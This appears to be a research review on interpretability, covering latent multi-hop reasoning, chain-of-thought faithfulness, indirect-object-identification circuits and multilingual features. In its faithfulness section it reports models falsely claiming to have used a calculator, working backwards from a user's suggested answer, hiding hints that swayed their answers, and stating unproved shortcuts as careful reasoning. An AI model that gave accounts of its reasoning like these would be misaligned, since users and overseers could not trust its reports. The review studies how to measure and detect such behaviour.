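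In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported results for commercial models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly and 34% of three-hop ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Some of those failures could be gaps in knowledge. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *ImplicitHop* by testing each model only on chains whose individual facts it had already answered correctly. They drew the chains at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and discarded any in which Wikidata linked the start directly to the answer or a name gave the answer away. With reasoning switched off, three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop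 questions correctly from memory. With four or more hops, they answered at most 12% correctly. When the prompt stated the facts, all three answered every two-hop question correctly, so they could follow the questions but had trouble combining facts they had to recall.

Small models can look similar on easier material. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) used 20 hand-written chains and three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. The models got nearly all the single facts right but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. Even if the chains were a random sample, 12 out of 20 would only put the rate between 36% and 81%. A typical wrong answer was "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests that the model took the first step and stopped. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a harder birth-year task and found that most models performed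 close to chance. Signs of latent two-hop reasoning appeared only in its largest training runs, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens.

None of these figures is a rate for Haiku. They are also success rates, which can be higher or lower than the rate at which a model uses the mechanism. A model that answers "Denmark" is marked wrong even though it has completed one of the two steps, while one that remembers the Dallas–Austin pairing is marked correct without completing either.

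Filtering out shortcuts fixes the second problem but changes which prompts are tested. In the remaining questions, only the bridge links the start to the answer. People often ask about well-known things, where shortcuts are common. A model may use the bridge less on those questions because a shortcut is enough, or more because it recalls both facts more reliably. We can't tell which from a rate of 37% to 64% on filtered chains, but that rate makes it hard to assume that models "routinely" complete both steps whenever they can recall both facts.

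### Why the answer is a matter of degree

A count of two-step prompts needs a rule for prompts like the Dallas one, where both routes were active. With attention held fixed, the influences in an attribution graph add up, so one could in principle split the push towards "Austin" into the part that passes through Texas, $c_T$, the part that comes directly from Dallas, $c_D$, and everything else, $c_R$. The share owed to the two-step route is then

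$$s = \frac{c_T}{c_T + c_D + c_R}.$$

Suppose that the share of the push supplied by the two-step route were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across many city prompts. If a share above 10% counts as two-step reasoning, the model reasons in two steps on 90% of the prompts. If the threshold is 50%, the figure is 50%, and if the threshold is 90%, the figure is 10%. The model would be doing the same thing in each case. Lindsey and colleagues don't report the share for Dallas, and negative contributions complicate the sum. For example, their graph includes a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when Haiku is about to say it.

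A different rule would count a prompt only if the answer depends on the route through Texas. On one prompt, that route might supply most of the push toward "Austin" and still be unnecessary, because the shortcut could produce the answer alone. On another, it might supply only a fifth of the push, but the model would answer "Houston" without it. For the same model, the number of prompts on which the route is active could therefore differ from the number on which it supplies most of the push, and both could differ from the number on which removing it would change the answer.

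The bridge can also be present to varying degrees. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models often retrieve the right bridge entity but don't use it in later layers. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) measured the effect of a partly formed bridge by editing facts in models and then asking two-hop questions that depended on the edit. At each layer where the second hop reads the bridge, it checked whether the model's internal state looked more like the new entity or the old one. Editing methods that made the state look more like the new entity in about half of those layers got 18% to 36% of the questions right. Two methods that did so in about two thirds of the layers got 51% and 53% of the questions right, and one that did so in 84% of the layers got 71%.

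*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption, also suggested by the Dallas diagram, that a model completes the first hop in earlier layers and the second in later ones.

For Haiku, the most useful result would therefore be a distribution instead of a single rate. Anthropic could draw city prompts at random, suppress the state features on each one, measure how far the probability of the right capital drops, and publish all the values. Readers could then apply their own threshold for "two-step reasoning" and see where Dallas falls in the distribution.

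## A cosine problem with a hint, and how often written reasoning is unfaithful

Haiku names the capital of Texas without writing out any steps. On harder questions, language models usually write some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It isn't guaranteed to be faithful, because a model generates it in the same way as any other text.

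Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements. Changing a step should change the answer, the answer should depend on the steps and not on something else, the steps should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. They relax the last requirement, since a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning faithfully. Studies that measure how often reasoning is unfaithful usually test only some of these requirements, most often whether the written steps leave out an important cause.

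### Three traced calculations

Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of Haiku's written reasoning. The first needs the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 64, so the written reasoning is faithful. The other two need the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute directly.

In one of these, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, so the claim is false regardless of the graph. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that Haiku guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. For example, Haiku might favour certain digits because cosines of random numbers tend to fall near 1 or −1.

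In the other, the user mentions having worked out the answer by hand and got a result of 4. Haiku has to find the cosine and multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5, divided one by the other, and wrote a cosine beginning with 0.8. The working presents the cosine as the reason for the 4, when in fact the 4 was the reason for the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. (The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, so the invented value happens to be fairly close.)

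The interventions support this account. Suppressing any group of features in the graph weakened the groups that depended on it. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku's response moved away from 0.8.

The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently produced working that ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This check doesn't rely on the graph, and it extends the finding from one prompt to several, though all are close variants of one problem.

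Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as "somewhat artificial". They also had a clear guess about what they would find, unlike in the rabbit couplet, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work in an audit where nobody knows what to look for. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The trace shows how Haiku worked backwards once it had picked up the hint, but how often it does this depends on when it picks up hints, which the trace doesn't explain.

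### Counting unacknowledged hints

Other researchers measure unfaithfulness from behaviour alone. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard test sets, MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the working acknowledged it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so by this definition their working was unfaithful in 75% and 61% of cases respectively.

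These percentages leave out every answer that the hint didn't change. Young's own study gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The five types of hint that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers in 29,880 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the changed answers. So about 30% of the changed answers were unfaithful, but these were only about 10% of all runs with such hints. If a model rarely follows hints, its reasoning will rarely be unfaithful in this way, even if it almost never acknowledges the hints it does follow.

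The rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's main figures come from a language model asked whether the working depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of models, which gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%. The results differed most for hints in which an expert suggests an answer, the type closest to the hint in the cosine problem. Models acknowledged these hints 53.9% of the time by the first method and 97.3% by the second, so the unfaithful share is about 46% or 3%, depending on the method.

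DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that keyword checks can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

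### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, with each pair comparing the same two things in opposite orders. In one pair, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model correctly answered "no" to the first question because the river is in the northern hemisphere. It often also answered "no" to the second, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

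The researchers collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the cosine trace, was unfaithful on about 359 pairs (7.42%). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, with two unfaithful pairs (0.04%) when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning first.

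These are rates for pairs of questions, so they don't measure the share of Haiku's responses that contain unfaithful reasoning. They are also sensitive to ambiguous wording. Earlier versions of the study, which used a weaker filter for ambiguous questions, reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

Reversing a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its working could accurately record bad recall. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't explain every case. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument without biased changes of fact. Another 52% involved only changes of fact, and these pairs are harder to classify. The test also misses some unfaithful working, because a model can answer both questions consistently and still misreport how it reached its answers.

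The same study found a closer parallel to the imaginary calculator in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and then stated the correct general answer without proving it. When the researchers generated new answers to problems with confirmed shortcuts like this one, 65% contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. This rate therefore also depends on the mix of questions.

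| Study | Prompt population | What counts as unfaithful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions with planted hints, two models | The hint changed the answer and the working doesn't acknowledge it | 75% and 61% of changed answers |
| Young | 498 such questions, 12 models | The same, with a different judge and more explicit hints | 10% to 60% of changed answers, depending on the model |
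| Arcuschin and colleagues | 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons, 15 models | Contradictory answers that follow the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" | 0.04% to 13.49% of pairs (Haiku 7.42%) |

### Whether the trace explains the counts

Barez and colleagues describe the cosine example and then, in the same paragraph, introduce the 25% and 39% acknowledgement rates with the word "overall". They conclude that a chain of thought "often functions as a post-hoc rationalisation". The rates come from two other models answering multiple-choice questions, and the trace covers none of those answers, but a reader could easily take the trace as an explanation of the rates.

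No study has shown that the mechanism in the cosine trace accounts for any particular share of the counted cases. Haiku's 7.42% can't be due to a user's hint, because the questions contained none. A similar mechanism might be involved if Haiku is biased towards "no" before it starts writing and then selects facts that support that answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of such biases in models' internal activity before the reasoning began, but they didn't trace how the biases affected the written reasoning.

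In the hint studies, a multiple-choice question about history has no intermediate number to obtain by division, so the mechanism would need a broader description, such as a step that takes its content from the answer it is supposed to support. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might also produce a glaringly illogical step, or a slight bias that builds up over many steps. It might affect only how the model frames the question, or only how it weighs the evidence at the end. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find out which of these happens.

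Two studies from 2026 have looked inside models on a larger scale. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models thousands of questions with hints, and kept only the responses that didn't mention the hint. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity just before the written reasoning began, to predict whether the hint would change the answer. The classifiers scored between 65% and 82% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. These scores could mean that the models settle on the hinted answer first and justify it afterwards, or that the classifiers simply detect questions the models can't answer, on which the models would follow almost any hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their classifiers rely on have any causal role.

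Lindsey and colleagues asked whether unfaithful reasoning leaves an internal signature that a program could detect. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, using attribution graphs of selected tokens in each sentence. It matched human labels on 69% to 78% of examples in four test sets, but transferred poorly between algebra problems and other subjects. The detector's score measures a mismatch between the graphs and the written steps, so it cannot show whether the model worked backwards.

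That accuracy is also too low for simply counting flagged responses, because false positives would inflate the count, as they could with planned rhymes. If 10% of responses were unfaithful and a detector misclassified a quarter of both the faithful and the unfaithful ones, it would flag 30% of all responses.

Difficulty probably matters too. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku's reasoning was unfaithful because the cosine was too hard for it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) offers some support for this. It measured how much a model's answer depended on steps other than those that should support it, and found that this dependence correlated with uncertainty about the answer in every model and dataset tested, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. But the measure was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

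### A study that could connect them

The check in which Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggested answer would be cheap to repeat on many problems. Each problem would have a step that the model can't compute, followed by a multiplication by some number $k$. If the user suggests the answer $h$, a model that works backwards will write roughly $h/k$ for the hard step. A model that guesses or calculates will write a value that doesn't depend on $h$. If the model works backwards on a share $q$ of the problems, the average value it writes, $\bar{x}$, will rise with the suggested answer at the rate

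$$\frac{\Delta \bar{x}}{\Delta h} = \frac{q}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = k\,\frac{\Delta \bar{x}}{\Delta h}.$$

With $k = 5$, an average rise of 0.12 for each extra unit in the suggested answer would mean that the model worked backwards on 60% of the problems. Researchers could then suppress the features for the suggested answer in a random sample of those cases to see how many used the route in the cosine trace.

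That would give a rate for one kind of arithmetic problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural population, starting from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and edited the prompt to see what changed the model's behaviour. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters. They selected behaviours that looked unexpected, so their results don't give a rate either. To estimate one, someone could apply the same edits to a random sample of conversations in which the user proposes an answer.

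The study would still need interventions inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that only read a model's activity, including natural language autoencoders, and none helped another model predict which edits would matter. Where an edit did matter, the cause appeared explicitly in the autoencoder's descriptions in only 0.6% of cases. To test for working backwards, researchers could take a random sample of responses with unacknowledged hints, replace the internal state at the hint with one from a run where the hint suggested a different answer, and regenerate each step of the working separately. If a step changed to support the new answer before the model had stated that answer, the response would count as working backwards in the broader sense.

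## The circuit for indirect object identification

Readers of a single-prompt trace may be tempted to generalise to many prompts. Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a mechanism found by averaging over many prompts operates on each one. Statisticians call this inference from a group to its members the ecological fallacy. The best-studied case in interpretability comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of predicting the indirect object at the end of an unfinished sentence. For example, the natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary".

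### A circuit found by averaging

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "duplicate token" heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads attend less to "John". "Name mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit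 has 26 heads in seven classes. One class copies the name only when the main name movers are switched off, and another, the "negative name movers", makes the right answer less likely.

To find these heads, the researchers used a form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output along chosen paths with its output from a copy of the sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one changed. They averaged this change over many random prompts and included the heads with the largest average effects in the circuit.

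"Interpretability in the Wild" includes some evidence that applies to individual prompts. One test, on 1,000 samples, calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that name movers copy whichever name they attend to, but it doesn't show that they find the right name in the same way each time.

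Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness. But according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), many later studies assumed that each task has a single circuit and that averaging over enough samples would find it.

### How an average can describe no prompt

The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness. Researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, often by substituting its activity on a different prompt, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

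$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(G)$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one in the full model, $m(C)$ is that lead when only the circuit is active, and $m(\varnothing)$ is that lead when no part of the circuit is active. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

A circuit can score 1 and still be wrong about every prompt. Suppose a model receives two equally common types of prompt, and four of its connections raise or lower the right answer's lead, which is zero when none of them is working.

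| Connection | Effect on type 1 prompts | Effect on type 2 prompts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Full model | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Circuit of A, B and C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A researcher who keeps every connection with an average effect of at least 1 gets a circuit of A, B and C. Its average lead of 5 equals the full model's, so its faithfulness is 1. But the full model never uses both A and B on the same prompt. D affects every prompt, yet the circuit omits it because its effects cancel out in the average. As a result, the circuit's lead is smaller than the full model's on every type 1 prompt and larger on every type 2 prompt.

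Real circuits can combine mechanisms in this way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied two unrelated tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, simple addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. The researchers then searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of prompts from both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the box circuit scored 0.60.

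In the mixed circuit, 15% of the edges (connections between components) came only from the addition circuit, 55% came only from the box circuit, and 28% were in both. Someone who didn't know that the prompts came from two tasks could have reported a single, highly faithful mechanism.

### One circuit for each prompt

One can test whether IOI prompts are mixed in this sense by tracing each prompt separately and comparing the results. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that needs only one run of the model per prompt. For each important head, the method looks for the "signals" that made the head attend to a particular word. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction to which the head is sensitive. The method removes the most influential signals until the head's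 attention to that word falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the components that produced those signals.

Franco and colleagues traced indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, using 100 prompts for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. No model had a single IOI circuit. The traces in each model fell into a small number of clusters, which corresponded to name order in GPT-2 and to wording in Pythia. In Gemma, the clusters corresponded only weakly to both.

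The two GPT-2 clusters differ in how the model finds the right name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head writes a matching mark at the end of the sentence, which leads a name mover to attend to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name comes first, so the model can't use that cue and relies on more general signals about parallel structure. The same name mover copies the name in both sentences, but the signals that direct it have negative similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions.

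The evidence for the clusters comes from all the traced prompts, but the detailed comparison uses one representative prompt for each name order. The descriptions of the signals are also less certain than the difference between the signals, because a language model wrote the descriptions, and in GPT-2 only 63% of the signals tested had a description that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than random text. The "second item" account is therefore an existence claim, even though the study covers many prompts.

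### Moving a circuit to another wording

Rai and colleagues instead tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including seven of IOI, that differed in features such as the number of people or whether the sentence was active or passive. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs of variants.

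In 43 pairs (32%), each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. The IOI results were worse: both circuits worked on each other's prompts in three pairs, only one did in 14, and neither did in four.

Each pair involves two transfer tests, and 172 of the 272 tests (63%) succeeded, so most transfers worked even though most pairs failed. For IOI, 20 of the 42 tests succeeded. The researchers counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so failures varied widely in severity. In one severe case, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

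Wu and colleagues attribute much of the variation between circuits to templates. For each of three tasks, including IOI, they took 1,000 samples in various templates and found a separate circuit for each sample in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The circuits grouped by template for every task in both models. The clearest case was GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. The templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

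They distinguish this from two other sources of variation. First, a search may return a different circuit when it is run on new prompts from the same template, a problem that their improved method for scoring edges reduces. Second, a circuit's faithfulness varies widely between individual prompts, which they consider mostly harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can be extreme when the full model shows little effect. If the right answer gains 0.02 in the full model and 0.06 in the circuit, the circuit scores 3 even though it is off by only 0.04.

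Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible, because people can express it in an unlimited number of templates. This follows only if new templates keep producing new circuits. In their clearest example, the templates produced only two groups, and Franco and colleagues also found a small number of clusters. Researchers could add templates written by different people and check whether the number of groups levels off. If it did, a task might need several circuits, but not an unlimited number.

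### Different edges, same computation

Some of these comparisons rely on the overlap between circuits' edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that low overlap is poor evidence of different mechanisms. Their main task was sequence copying rather than IOI, so after seeing "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model has to predict "D". They kept the task and format fixed and varied only how common the words were.

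The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers searched for circuits three times in each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, close to the 0.39 overlap between repeated searches within the same band. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore came from the search itself, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

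The researchers then asked whether the edges found for only one band did anything special for that band. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each. They defined transfer efficiency as

$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band where the edges were found}}.$$

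The values ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so edges labelled as specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. A value near zero would have meant that the edges helped only their own band. These percentages measure the benefit of the extra edges, not the accuracy of whole circuits.

The circuits also shared a core of edges, though its importance depends on how strictly the core is defined. The edges found in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, whose accuracy was too low for a stable estimate.

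To check that the test doesn't always show transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a task with two known mechanisms. Depending on the first token, a small model had to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In the six trained models where separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components, the average transfer efficiency was −6%. The test can evidently detect different mechanisms, at least in simple cases.

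This weakens any argument based on overlap alone, but it doesn't refute the IOI results. Changing word frequency is a smaller change than reordering names or rewriting a sentence. Rai and colleagues also tested transfer directly and found it often failed. The copying study defines circuits only by which components are connected, whereas the difference Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 was in the information passed between components. However, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, Franco and colleagues didn't test whether circuits from one cluster work on another.

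The copying study also gives a reason to interpret one-way transfers cautiously. In its largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Under a pass-or-fail rule like the one Rai and colleagues used, that gap could count as a one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits and still interpret the results as evidence of a single mechanism. Some of the 86 one-way pairs could have a similar explanation.

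### Two IOI circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for IOI circuits that were as different as possible. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's about 32,500 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each circuit still chose the right name every time when the researchers set all other edges to zero. They repeated the search until they had 20 circuits, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

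They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but their results give a reason to doubt that these mechanisms are independent. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. If the second circuit were a separate mechanism, it should have kept working mostly as before. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes once the first circuit is gone.

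A circuit that works in isolation may also work differently from the intact model. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to one attention head, then to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to and normally make the right answer less likely.

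A plausible explanation is that the three-edge circuit cuts off the inputs that direct the head's attention, so the head attends equally to every word. Since "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, the head would suppress "John" twice as strongly, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. In the intact model, removing any two of the three edges reduced accuracy to about 31%, so the edges matter there too, but not necessarily for the same reason.

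Another result supports the split by name order. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using those three edges, it found good circuits for each name order separately but none for IOI as a whole.

### What the non-uniqueness theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why very different circuits can do the same job. Suppose that each edge $e$ adds an amount $\mathbf{J}_e(x)$ to the scores of the possible next words on prompt $x$, and that these amounts simply add up. A circuit's effect is then the sum over its edges. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that two sets with little overlap could easily have almost the same sum. The theorem considers two such sets whose sums on prompt $x$, written $S_A(x)$ and $S_B(x)$, satisfy

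$$\left|S_A(x) - S_B(x)\right| \le \delta$$

for every word's score on every prompt.

For the last step, suppose that the full model's top answer always leads by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and that no score in either circuit differs from the full model's by more than $\delta$. The top answer can lose at most $\delta$ and a rival can gain at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is less than $\gamma/2$, the top answer therefore stays the same, and both circuits match the full model's accuracy.

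The theorem assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that a matching pair of circuits with low overlap exists. It also assumes that both circuits stay close to the full model, which doesn't follow from their being close to each other. For example, two circuits that contributed nothing would match each other perfectly. Finally, the proof assumes that edge effects add approximately linearly around the full model, but the IOI circuits leave out about 96% of its edges, which is a very large change.

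The paper's supporting argument that matching pairs must exist compares the number of possible circuits with the number of distinguishable outputs. If there are more circuits than outputs, at least two circuits must share an output. But each additional prompt multiplies the number of possible outputs. In the proof's simplified description, GPT-2 small has 156 edges and therefore about $10^{47}$ possible circuits. If every prompt had ten distinguishable results, 47 prompts would give about as many combinations. With more prompts than that, the argument no longer guarantees a match, and the extra requirement of low overlap lowers the limit further.

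The theorem therefore shows how circuits could fail to be unique, but the experiments are better evidence that this happens. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used ACDC, an established method that removes edges one at a time, and changed only the arbitrary order in which it visited heads within a layer. The resulting IOI circuits contained 608 different edges in total, but only 174 of these appeared in every circuit.

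### When two graphs show the same mechanism

To count how often a model uses a mechanism, researchers need a rule for deciding whether two prompts use the same one. For IOI in GPT-2, the answer depends on the level of description. Both name orders use one mechanism if the rule compares the role of the name mover that Franco and colleagues examined, but two if it compares the signals that direct that head. If the rule compares exact edges, each of the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found would count as a different mechanism, although all came from the same task.

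The right level depends on what the count is for. Knowing the role of each head may be enough to tell whether switching off the name movers would disrupt the task. Predicting which new wordings will make the model fail would probably require knowing what signals the heads use.

Exact edges are a poor choice for most purposes because they vary even between searches on the same kind of prompt. Any measure of overlap needs that variation as a baseline. For example, the overlap between graphs for different US cities is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between graphs for rewordings of a question about one city.

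Tests of function are more informative than measures of overlap. One test applies a circuit from one prompt type to another, and vice versa, with a limit set in advance on how much performance it may lose. Another swaps internal states. In the copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the model's state at the last position with its state from a prompt in a different frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt that supplied the state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within the same band worked about equally well. This shows that the states at that position are interchangeable, though the model could still have reached them through different computations.

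Even a good test of whether two prompts use the same mechanism may not sort prompts into distinct groups. In the box task, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for neighbouring positions in the list had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an overlap of 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance. Each position may therefore match the next without the first matching the eighth. The number of mechanisms then depends on where the researcher chooses to divide them, because there is no natural boundary.

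A prevalence claim can avoid this problem by comparing every prompt with one fixed reference. Researchers would describe the mechanism in one case, such as the route through "second item in a pair" in the sentence about Jack and Kelly, and specify which interventions should change the answer and how. They would then run those interventions on a random sample of IOI sentences and report the share that responded as predicted. That share would be the rate for one defined mechanism, regardless of what the model did on the other prompts.

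## Mechanisms that were counted after they were found

Running an intervention on every prompt in a sample is slow, so researchers usually count something easier, such as whether a feature is active or how much influence it has in an attribution graph. Lindsey and colleagues followed up three of their case studies this way. These counts cover far more prompts than the original examples, but they are counts of features, and a feature can be active without the model using the circuit it belongs to.

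### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the three graphs looked much alike. Multilingual features for smallness and antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features tracked the language of the text and selected the right word. They then replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language, but the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activity.

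The groups the researchers had labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature must be active to appear in a graph, so those 10 are among the 20. The other 10 were active on all three prompts but were pruned from at least one graph because they had too little influence on the answer.

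The lower figure is strict because it excludes any feature missing from even one graph. If each of the 20 features independently had a 79% chance of appearing in each language's graph, only about half would appear in all three ($0.79^3 \approx 0.49$). The graphs could therefore agree fairly well and still share only 10 features. Both figures come from only one question in three translations, and from features already chosen because they looked multilingual.

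For a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, along with French and Chinese translations written by Claude. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active anywhere in one version and those active anywhere in the other. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, since some features are active on almost any text. Features in the early and late layers were highly language-specific, and those in the middle layers were much less so. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French.

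This supports a prevalence claim about features, with a varied set of texts and a baseline. It doesn't show how often Haiku uses the same circuit in two languages, because a feature counted towards the overlap whether or not it affected what the model would write next. Even in the antonym example, the graph leaves out an important step, because the antonym features seem to act on "large" by changing where the model attends, which the method doesn't trace.

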